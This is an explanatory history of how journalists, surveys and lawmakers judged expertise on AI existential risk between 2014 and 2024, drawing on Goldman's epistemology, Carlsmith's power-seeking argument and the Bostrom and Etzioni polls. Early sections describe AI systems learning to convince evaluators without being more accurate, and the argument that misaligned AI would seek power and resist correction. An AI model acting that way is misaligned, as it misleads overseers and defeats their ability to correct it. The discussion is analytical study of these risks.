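# Who counted as an expert on AI danger, 2014 to 2024

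## The claim in dispute, and how a layperson can judge experts

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures in computing, raised versions of this worry in the twentieth century, but it became a regular subject for newspapers and parliaments only between 2014 and 2024. During those ten years, the people whom journalists, lawmakers and commentators treated as authorities on it changed. In 2014 the best-known voices were a physicist, an entrepreneur and a philosopher. By 2024 they were more often scientists who had pioneered the technology, people who had worked inside the leading AI companies, and members of government-appointed panels.

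None of these people, alarmed or reassuring, could point to a past case. That makes it unusually hard for a non-specialist to decide whom to believe, which is a reason to state exactly what they disagreed about.

### The claim

The claim is that AI systems more capable than people might pursue goals nobody intended, and that people might be unable to stop them.

None of this requires a machine to be conscious or malicious. Developers build the leading systems with deep learning. Instead of writing rules, they feed examples to a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections until the network makes fewer mistakes. Developers choose the examples and the measure of success, but they cannot fully predict what the network will learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two ways this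 can go wrong. First, the measure of success may not match what the developers wanted. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate. Second, the system may learn the wrong lesson from its examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

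A missed coin harms nobody. The step from there to catastrophe runs through an argument about power, which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out in detail. For almost any objective, a system that plans well and understands the world will do better with more resources and more freedom of action. If its objective is wrong, it therefore has a reason to resist the people trying to correct it. Carlsmith compares this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the cleaners. The full argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070, and each assumes the ones before it:

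1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power (science, strategy, persuasion), that make plans, and that understand what power would do for those plans.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
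4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing damage of more than a trillion dollars.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the probability of the whole chain at about 5% in April 2021, called the figure highly unstable, and raised it above 10% in May 2022. Such figures move easily because small changes to each premise compound. Few people could say with confidence whether they would give every premise 60% or 70%, yet the first yields just under 5% for the whole chain and the second about 12%.

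Sceptics reject different steps in the argument for the claim. Some hold that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, others that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Carlsmith also concedes that one popular argument, an analogy with chimpanzees, is weaker than it sounds. It holds that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because they are cleverer, so machines cleverer than humans would control ours. But chimpanzees are cleverer than mice and never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will shape the machines they build.

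### Four questions that call for different knowledge

People who argue about "AI risk" are often answering different questions.

- How fast will AI improve? This calls for knowledge of machine learning, but also of computing costs, investment and economic growth.
- Will people be able to control very capable systems? This is mostly a technical matter, closer to computer security than to building a better product, because the system itself may work against the safeguards.
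- How likely is catastrophe overall? An answer has to combine the previous two with guesses about companies, armies and governments, and then turn the result into a probability.
- What should anyone do about it? Here facts run out. The answer depends on what a precaution costs, who pays, and how much risk a society will accept.

Authority on one of these does not carry over to the rest. In his 2021 essay *AI Timelines*, Holden Karnofsky went through the sub-questions behind a forecast of very powerful AI and found that they touched neuroscience, economic history, probability theory and the study of animal behaviour, as well as AI. He concluded that no job or credential makes someone the expert on the forecast. He compared relying only on AI researchers to asking solar panel developers to forecast climate change. In both cases, he argued, the developers have some of the relevant knowledge,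 but building a thing and predicting its future are separate skills.

Similarly, knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to control it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) compares this to construction, where someone can know everything about cement without knowing where to put the emergency exits. That paper is partisan and treats scepticism as an error to be explained, but there is some evidence for the gap. In the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 63% of the AI experts were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", the standard name for the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have the same reasons to seek power. Even so, 77% agreed that catastrophic risks deserve to be taken seriously. People who knew such concepts tended to see more risk, and the paper suggests that much scepticism comes from not having read the literature.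 It could just as easily be that people who are already worried are more likely to read it.

People who assign the same probability to an AI catastrophe can still disagree about what to do. Carlsmith does not address that question. Karnofsky argues that waiting for expert consensus could mean acting too late. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, answer that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a number nobody can explain does not provide one. This dispute is about legitimacy, so a better understanding of neural networks would not settle it.

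### Deference, and why a layperson needs it

Deference means adopting a belief, or shifting towards it, because someone judged more competent holds it. People do this when they take medicines or cross bridges. Assessing AI risk without deferring would require mastering several research fields, and most people have to vote, invest or choose a career before they could do that.

When experts contradict each other, a layperson needs some way to decide which of them to trust. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) posed this problem in its usual form, asking whether a novice can, without becoming an expert, have good reason to trust one expert over a rival. An earlier philosopher, John Hardwig, had described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. Goldman thought it need not be, because a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a belief may still have reasons to think that the expert's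 are good. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a more recent critique, notes that working out the issue for oneself is even less promising than choosing between experts, because their training gives them such a large advantage.

Goldman also separates being an expert from being known as one. An expert in the strong sense holds many true beliefs about the main questions of a field and can find true answers to new ones. An expert in the weak sense knows the evidence and the state of the debate. A reputational expert is someone many people believe to be an expert, rightly or not. On existential risk from AI, many people could show that they were experts in the weak sense. Nobody could show that they were experts in the strong sense, because nobody had the correct answers to check theirs against. The change between 2014 and 2024 was in people's reputations as experts.

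### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman argues that a novice can judge experts by looking at their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, third-party appraisals such as credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. He has doubts about each of these even in ordinary disputes, and there is more reason for doubt when the dispute is about an event that has never happened.

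A novice can judge experts partly by their arguments. Most of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. But the novice can still see whether each side answers the other. If one side rebuts every point and the other leaves those rebuttals unanswered, that is some evidence that the first side knows more, though a practised debater can give the same impression. In the AI dispute, the decisive premises concerned machines that did not yet exist, so the experts could not tell whether they were true either. A point may have gone unanswered because it was right or because nobody could test it.

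Agreement looks sturdier, and Goldman shows with a little probability theory when it is not. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for two experts' believing it. Learning that both believe H should multiply the odds on H by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose each expert would endorse a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. One endorsement multiplies the odds by four, which raises a novice's confidence from 50% to 80%. A second, independent endorsement raises it to about 94%. But if the second expert follows the first just as often when the first is wrong as when the first is right, the second endorsement adds nothing, and neither would a thousand more like it. Independence usually comes from separate experiments or observations, but nobody can run an experiment on extinction,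 so people are left reading one another. Karnofsky, who took the risk seriously, conceded that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular.

Credentials are a form of agreement among experts, since established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and facts those experts consider fundamental. They are good evidence of expertise when the line of people awarding them goes back to someone with proven results. A doctorate in machine learning certifies that its holder can build and test learning systems. No institution certifies the ability to judge whether humanity would survive a superhuman system, and none would know how to tell which candidates have that ability.

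An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The AI case is harder to judge because every side had interests. Companies wanted customers and light regulation, and safety researchers needed funders to believe in the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people become AI researchers partly because they already believe AI will change the world, so the profession may overrate AI's power for harm as well as for good. Evidence of bias helps a novice choose between experts when it discredits only one of them, but when it applies to them all, it lowers confidence in everyone's testimony without showing who is right.

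The remaining evidence is experts' track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence a novice can get. His example is an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Only an astronomer can predict it today, but anyone there on the day can check whether it happens. A novice who repeatedly sees such predictions come true can infer that the astronomer knows the subject, without learning any astronomy. Nobody could confirm a prediction of human extinction this way, because nobody would survive to see it come true.

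A good record on other questions can at least partly substitute for the missing one when judging forecasts of the speed of AI progress, because predictions about next year's systems can be checked next year. It is much weaker evidence for judging estimates of the overall chance of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never reports a figure below 1%. That forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million scored forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher. They use this result to argue against high estimates of AI risk, but it also applies to an estimate of one in a million, which no track record could confirm.

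Experience and confidence are poor substitutes for a track record. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein found that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. Fire commanders and nurses in neonatal wards meet both conditions. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, but the results showed that his assessments were nearly worthless. Strong feelings about AI and extinction, in either direction, are closer to those assessments than to the nurses' judgments.

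### The groups that claimed authority

Nine groups put themselves forward, or found journalists and politicians putting them forward:

- Eminent scientists from other fields, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking, who brought general scientific prestige.
- Entrepreneurs, above all Elon Musk, who had money in technology and a large audience.
- Philosophers, such as Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set out the case for worry at length.
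- AI academics, such as Stuart Russell, who taught and published in the field itself.
- Deep learning pioneers: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks.
- AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced systems from causing catastrophe or escaping human control.
- AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as bias, surveillance and concentrated corporate power.
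- Company insiders, current or former staff of leading AI companies who speak from what they learned there.
- Forecasters, including "superforecasters", people selected for a proven record of accurate short-range predictions, usually about politics and economics.

The groups overlap. Hinton was an academic and a pioneer, and for ten years he also worked at Google.

### Five deep learning results, 2012 to 2023

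The argument over who counted as an expert ran alongside rapid technical progress, and five results came up in it again and again.

- AlexNet, 2012. A neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. It showed that large networks, given enough data and fast graphics chips, could beat methods that engineers had refined by hand for years.
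- AlphaGo, 2016. A program from the Google-owned company DeepMind beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Many specialists had thought such a win was about a decade away.
- GPT-3, 2020. This language model from the company OpenAI could attempt translation, arithmetic or simple programming after seeing a few examples in its instructions, with no retraining. It was much larger than its predecessor but similar in design, which suggested that scale alone could buy general ability.
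- ChatGPT, 2022. OpenAI put a chat window on a model only modestly better than those it already had, and about a million people signed up within five days. Its main effect was on the public, who could now try the technology for themselves.
- GPT-4, 2023. OpenAI reported that this model scored around the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, where the model behind the first ChatGPT had scored around the bottom tenth. The two releases were less than four months apart.

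## 2014 to 2016: famous outsiders warn, and both sides cite AI researchers

### The warnings

In May 2014 the British newspaper *The Independent* published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, prompted by a Johnny Depp film about a superhuman machine. They argued that dismissing such machines as science fiction could be a historic mistake. They wrote that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that a machine with superhuman intelligence could keep improving its own design. It might outwit financial markets, manipulate politicians and invent weapons that nobody understood. They granted that AI might also help to end war, disease and poverty, but argued that people were not preparing for it as they presumably would if aliens sent word that they would arrive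 in a few decades. Hardly anyone outside a few nonprofit institutes, they wrote, was doing serious research on AI's long-term risks.

The headline named only Hawking, but the newspaper printed all the authors' credentials beneath the article. Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physicists, and Wilczek had a Nobel Prize. Only Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, worked in AI.

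Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out two months later. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a mind far cleverer than the best humans at nearly everything, from science to social skills. He argued that such a mind would be hard to control and might take over the world to achieve whatever goals it had. He also wrote that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, noted that the book had been a *New York Times* bestseller and that Elon Musk and Bill Gates had endorsed it.

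Most people met the idea in a much shorter form. Musk, who ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, tweeted in August 2014 that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October he took questions at an aerospace conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Live Science, in *Elon Musk* (2014), reported him saying there that, if he had to guess, humanity's "biggest existential threat" was probably AI. Kedmey (2014) quoted another of his phrases in the title *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. Entrepreneur, in a report also called *Elon Musk*, noted that he had invested in AI companies himself.

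Hawking went further in December. When the BBC asked about his new speech system, which used a basic form of AI, he replied that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC put the warning at the top of its article, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. In January 2015 a Reddit user asked Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, how serious a threat machine superintelligence would be. According to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, Gates expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, and to become a concern a few decades later. He did not understand why some people were unconcerned. One of them was Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, who had said a few days earlier that he did not believe AI presented any great risks, according to *Bill Gates* in The Week.

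Musk, Hawking and Gates made their most widely repeated remarks in answer to questions, Musk at an aerospace event, Hawking in an interview about a speech synthesiser and Gates in an online chat. None of them gave an argument that a listener could check, and people repeated only the conclusion and the famous name attached to it.

### The objection that none of them worked in AI

The obvious reply was that these men were not AI experts. In Goldman's terms, their reputations as experts were in other subjects. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) later called them "expanding experts", people with undeniable knowledge of their own fields but questionable knowledge of AI. Galanos followed their statements from the press into government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States between 2014 and 2018, and found AI experts largely absent from the debate.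 Journalists could have found an AI expert fairly easily, since Russell had signed the *Independent* article.

Laypeople differed on whether famous people counted as experts. A writer for the economics website Econlib (2017) admitted to perhaps knowing nothing about AI, but counted Hawking, Musk, Gates and Bostrom among the experts. The writer concluded that such a sharp division in the field was a reason to take the threat seriously.

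Andrew Ng was the researcher whom reporters most often contrasted with the famous outsiders. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In February 2015 the news site Fusion interviewed him for *The case against killer robots*, an article whose full title described him as "a guy actually working on artificial intelligence". Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars in hundreds of years and then suffer terribly from crowding and pollution, he said, but nothing productive could be done about it now.

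Ng's comparison was about timing. He conceded that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he thought this was far off because human-level AI would need new algorithms. Translation programs had by then been trained on far more English and Chinese than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He reasoned that humans must therefore learn very differently. When the reporter asked whether he expected sentient AI within 40 years, he did not answer directly.

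Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that worked on the risk, had already answered this sort of argument in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, which the World Economic Forum published in December 2014. He agreed that human-level AI was probably not close, and he expected it later than most AI scientists did. But he thought making it safe would take several decades of research and coordination, as with climate change, so work might need to start early even if the danger was distant. Ng and Muehlhauser therefore disagreed less about the date than about whether anyone could do useful work so far in advance, and building speech recognition or search engines gave Ng no special knowledge of that question.

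The comparison with Mars continued to circulate without its original reasoning. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that Ng repeated it at a conference in San Francisco on 9 March 2016, the date of AlphaGo's first win over Lee Sedol.

### Two lists of researchers

In May 2015 Ramez Naam, a technology writer who had once briefed Gates at Microsoft, published *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He began by saying that, as far as he knew, Musk, Hawking and Gates had never worked substantially with AI. He then quoted four people who had: Ng; Yann LeCun, who directed Facebook's AI research; Michael Littman, a professor at Brown University; and Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. All four played down the danger. Naam did not explain how he had picked them. The Libertarian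 Republic republished the list, and Littman's department publicised that version in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (Polhemus, 2015).

Much of what the four said was about machines waking up. Littman thought it unrealistic that computers would suddenly wake up and turn on people, though he did worry about trading programs crashing the economy. Ng saw no path to consciousness. Etzioni said that the popular fear confused intelligence with autonomy, as if a clever computer would invent its own goals. Bostrom argued that a system could do the damage while pursuing a goal people had given it, without being conscious or inventing goals. Muehlhauser had made a similar point five months earlier, saying the danger was that a machine would wipe out humanity as a side effect of using every available resource. Goldman advises novices to watch whether each side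 answers the other, and the researchers quoted on Naam's list were mostly answering the films rather than Bostrom.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published a counter-list, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on 22 May. In it, he accused Naam and several journalists of quoting only the same few sceptics. Unlike Naam, he stated his criteria. Those listed had to be full professors at good universities with highly cited papers, or respected scientists at large companies. They also had to work on AI or machine learning and have made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". (The singularity is the supposed moment when machines begin to improve themselves faster than people can follow.) He asked readers to send corrections.

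Ten living researchers qualified under these rules, along with Alan Turing and I. J. Good. They included Russell; Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error; and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a specialist in neural networks who called Russell's concerns reasonable. Legg had predicted an AI boom around 2020, which came roughly when he expected, followed by a decade of rapid progress. He expected the risks to become practically important after machines passed human level in the mid-2020s.

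Alexander's list refuted the claim that no serious AI researcher was worried, but it could not show how many were, because he had looked only for people who held the view he was documenting. The "and/or" in his rules also let in people who expected very powerful AI but did not fear it, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted that robots would surpass humans by 2050 and looked forward to it. Naam's list had the same weakness in the opposite direction, and he did not publish his rules.

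Neither man was a neutral compiler. Naam added his own argument against the danger, that nobody would want to buy a car with opinions about where to go. Alexander thanked people at MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with the risk, for their help. Two days later the institute promoted his list to its readers in Krakovna's *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015).

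Alexander did not want his list to suggest that AI researchers were sharply divided. He argued that sceptics kept saying human-level AI was a long way off and nobody should ban AI research, and that the people most worried about AI agreed on both points. He quoted LeCun, who thought an AI uprising very unlikely and very distant but still wanted researchers to think about it and design precautions. He also quoted Horvitz, whom journalists had presented as a leading sceptic, telling an American radio interviewer that the stakes justified some early effort even if the chance was small. Reporters could cite Horvitz for either side, depending on which interview they used.

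Alexander's reconciliation works for LeCun and Horvitz but not for Ng, who had said that research on the problem was pointless for now. Alexander also conceded a serious disagreement over how fast AI would improve. If it went from roughly human level to far beyond that very quickly, people would have to solve the problem beforehand, but if it improved slowly, they could deal with trouble as it appeared.

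### Why Stuart Russell's word did not settle it

Russell was an AI researcher by any reasonable standard. About 1,200 universities used his textbook, by Alexander's count, and he had been arguing publicly since 2013 that AI could be dangerous. But his standing did not settle the question among machine learning researchers.

David Krueger, now a professor at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, was entering the field at the time. In his serialised memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, he writes that he had not expected to see real AI in his lifetime until he heard about deep learning. He remembers people around him dismissing Russell as a "GOFAI" ("good old-fashioned AI") researcher. Researchers who trained neural networks used the term for programs built from logic and hand-written rules, which they thought obsolete. They did not take Russell's textbook on the whole field as proof that he understood the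 methods that had started to work.

The success of AlexNet in 2012 had made Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun the people journalists wanted to hear from, and Krueger recalls all three playing down the danger. By Krueger's account, Bengio soon went from calling the danger nonsense to calling it a valid concern that a few people should study. Krueger suspects the three had been underdogs for so long that they did not want to hear their success might be bad news.

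Krueger wrote this account from memory more than ten years later, and he had been on the worried side throughout. Between instalments, he corrected himself about whether Russell began speaking out before or after Bostrom's book. Other evidence does support parts of the account. Galanos, in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, also describes AI expertise as split between a symbolic camp, which works with logic and rules, and a connectionist one, which works with neural networks. And when LeCun called for precautions in 2015, he added that, as Bengio had written, "we have quite a bit of time", which fits Krueger's memory of Bengio's later position.

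Krueger's guess about motives is weaker, because there was another reason for caution. LeCun wrote in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades". Earlier generations of researchers had promised too much and lost their funding, so a researcher could have disliked talk of superintelligence, hopeful or fearful, for that reason alone.

Russell remembered the mood differently. In a passage Alexander quoted, he said that senior people who had never shown concern in public were privately coming to think that the field should take the problem very seriously. He and Krueger may both have been right about the people they talked to. To learn what the rest of the field thought, someone had to ask people who hadn't been chosen for their opinions.

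### What Müller and Bostrom asked, and whom

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had already run a questionnaire in 2012 and 2013. Bostrom used the results in his book, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the full account. The AI pioneer Donald Michie had polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

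Müller and Bostrom wanted a definition that would not start an argument about the nature of intelligence, so they asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Assuming that HLMI would exist at some point, respondents then estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty. For the last main question, they made the same assumption and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad, which the questionnaire described as existential catastrophe.

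The invitations went to four groups. The first had attended a 2011 conference that Müller organised on the philosophy and theory of AI. The second had attended two conferences that Müller and Bostrom hosted in Oxford in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build machines with broad, human-like ability. The other two groups were the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

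| Group | Invited | Replied | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Average probability of "on balance bad" | Average probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 13% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 13% | 8% |
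| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 13% | 18% |

The median respondent across all groups gave a 10% chance that machines would far surpass humans within two years of HLMI, and a 75% chance within thirty years. Among the most-cited authors, the medians were 5% and 50%. Respondents most often chose cognitive science (48%) as among the research approaches that would contribute most to HLMI. Only 40% chose artificial neural networks, although the survey took place in the months just after AlexNet.

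The overall figures depend heavily on who replied. Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI researchers by citation. The largest group had attended a conference on building general intelligence, and might be expected to think it was coming soon. The mix of respondents affects the danger figure even more than the dates. Removing the conference group lowers the average probability of existential catastrophe from 18% to about 12%, and the average for the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors together is about 7%.

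In early 2017, Walsh also put the HLMI question to 200 authors from two AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI authors and 2065 among the robotics experts. Readers of a news website who took the same survey gave a median of 2039, almost the same as Müller and Bostrom's respondents.

People who thought the subject foolish may also have refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people at random from those who had not answered and pressed them by email. The three who replied did not on the whole expect HLMI later than the earlier respondents did, but three replies are too few to show whether skeptics had stayed away. Müller and Bostrom said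 that they had set out to measure opinion and had not produced well-founded predictions.

### How 18% became "1 in 5 experts"

The most widely repeated figure was the 18% for existential catastrophe. It is the average probability that respondents gave that outcome. Müller and Bostrom say the numbers in that table are means, and respondents did not have to choose one outcome, so 18% cannot be the share who chose catastrophe.

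Naked Security's *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an 'existential threat'*, an article on a computer security company's blog, reported the average probability of 18% as if it were the share of respondents who expected catastrophe. An average of about 18% could mean that all 170 respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 18%, in which case none thought it likely, or that 31 were certain of it and the rest ruled it out. The writer then concluded that even if everyone who had ignored the survey was an optimist, one in twenty prominent AI researchers expected catastrophe. That figure is roughly 18% of the 31% who replied, which again treats the average as a share of respondents.

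The headline also dropped the condition that HLMI exists and replaced "catastrophe" with "threat". Someone who gives catastrophe a 3% chance might well agree that AI poses an existential threat, so the survey cannot show how many experts would have agreed with the headline.

Careful readers made mistakes too. Alexander wrote that "75% believe" superintelligence would follow within thirty years of human-level AI, but 75% was the probability the median respondent gave. Muehlhauser, who had an obvious interest in alarming figures, reported the survey correctly. He called the numbers average probabilities and quoted the 8% given by the most-cited authors instead of the 18%. He added that people who build search engines and military drones are not experts at long-term forecasting.

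### Etzioni's poll, and how it became a headline

Etzioni thought that Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 he had the main American association for AI research, known as AAAI, send an anonymous one-question poll to 193 of its fellows, a title it gives for significant and sustained contributions to the field. The poll quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, summarises the results in *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Eighty fellows replied, or 41%:

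- in the next 10 years: 0%
- in the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5% (6 people)
- in more than 25 years: 67.5% (54 people)
- never: 25% (20 people)

Etzioni's survey had a better sample of senior AI researchers than Müller and Bostrom's. More of them answered, none were recruited through a conference on AGI, and 44 gave their names, including Hinton and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. But the questionnaire was much worse. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 had to choose the same answer as one who expected it in the year 3000, and Etzioni did not ask about danger.

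That September, *MIT Technology Review* published the results under the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. Etzioni added the 67.5% who had answered "more than 25 years" to the 25% who had answered "never", and wrote that for all 92.5%, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". None of the respondents had used that phrase, and it changed the meaning of the larger group's answer by grouping 54 people who expected superintelligence to arrive with 20 who thought it never would. The title also follows from the poll only if nobody considers something a threat when they expect it more than 25 years from now.

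Besides the numbers, Etzioni cited comments from some of the fellows, one of whom wrote that superintelligence was most likely centuries away. Etzioni also pointed out that AI had mastered chess and Go, but that the programs that attempted science tests for eighth-graders (children of about 13) had failed to score above 60%. That was a fair description of AI in 2016 but a poor guide to how long those limits would last, as GPT-4's bar exam result came seven years later.

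His own opinion was milder than the title. The article lists the risk of superintelligence among the valid concerns about AI. When Carmichael (2016) interviewed him for *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, he said malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years. News coverage simplified his view. Brown, in *A.I. Experts*, told readers "Not to Worry", based on a poll that did not include a question about whether to worry. *MIT Technology Review* later softened the title of his article to say that most experts thought AI less of a threat than readers might suppose, which the poll could not show either.

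### The rebuttal

Russell, one of the 54, had answered "more than 25 years" and was then counted among the experts who saw no threat. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

Dafoe and Russell showed that the two surveys' results on timing were consistent. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey had given 2050 as the median year by which high-level machine intelligence had an even chance of arriving, and only even odds that superintelligence would follow within thirty years. People with those views would have chosen "more than 25 years" in the 2016 survey. So would Bostrom, who had written that the medians in his own survey gave too little weight to later dates. Dafoe and Russell remarked that the 2016 survey could also have supported a headline that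 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI inevitable.

Their argument was weaker when they used Müller and Bostrom's survey to show that experts were worried. They reported that more than half of the most-cited authors saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". That group had 29 people, and the figure combines two very different outcomes. On average, the group gave a 13% chance to a bad result short of catastrophe and an 8% chance to a catastrophic one. The survey showed that many leading researchers took the possibility of a bad outcome seriously, but not that most of them feared extinction. AI Impacts asked a much larger group of researchers about extremely bad outcomes that same year.

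Dafoe and Russell's main argument, which did not depend on a survey, was that a danger more than 25 years away is still a danger. Otherwise, they argued, governments could have ignored climate change. Etzioni had also complained that pessimists forget AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this complaint to telling nuclear engineers who study meltdowns that they are forgetting about cheap electricity.

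They took their best-known example from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the neutron-induced chain reaction, in which each split atom releases particles that split others. Detailed designs for reactors and bombs followed within a few years. Russell had used the story before to answer people who said AI could pose no conceivable risk for centuries.

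The story shows that the leading expert in a field can be badly wrong about what the field cannot do, and that years of slow progress don't rule out a sudden idea. But Russell chose it knowing how it ended, and nobody collects the cases in which an eminent scientist called something moonshine and was right. AI's founders had made the opposite mistake when they promised human-level machines within a few decades. If we take Russell's example seriously, it weakens the authority of AI researchers in general, including the ones who agreed with him.

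Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, was brief and friendly. He said he should not have quoted one of the anonymous comments, which compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and that he had apologised to Bostrom by email. He thought he and his critics agreed that data was needed and that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not reply to the charge that he had never asked the fellows about a threat. On the other disagreements, he wrote, "time will tell".

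He later proposed some early warning signs in an article for the same magazine, which a reader summarised in *New article from Oren Etzioni*. They included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that could formulate their own learning problems, and success at limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He thought that passing the full test would come too late to serve as a warning.

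## 2016 to 2022: AI safety gains academic standing, and AI ethics offers a rival authority

### The danger restated as engineering problems

In June 2016, three months after Etzioni polled the AAAI fellows about superintelligence, six machine learning researchers published a paper on AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) left his question aside and discussed accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. Its main example was an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The six researchers worked on modern machine learning at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, so nobody could dismiss them as physicists or as specialists in an obsolete kind of AI.

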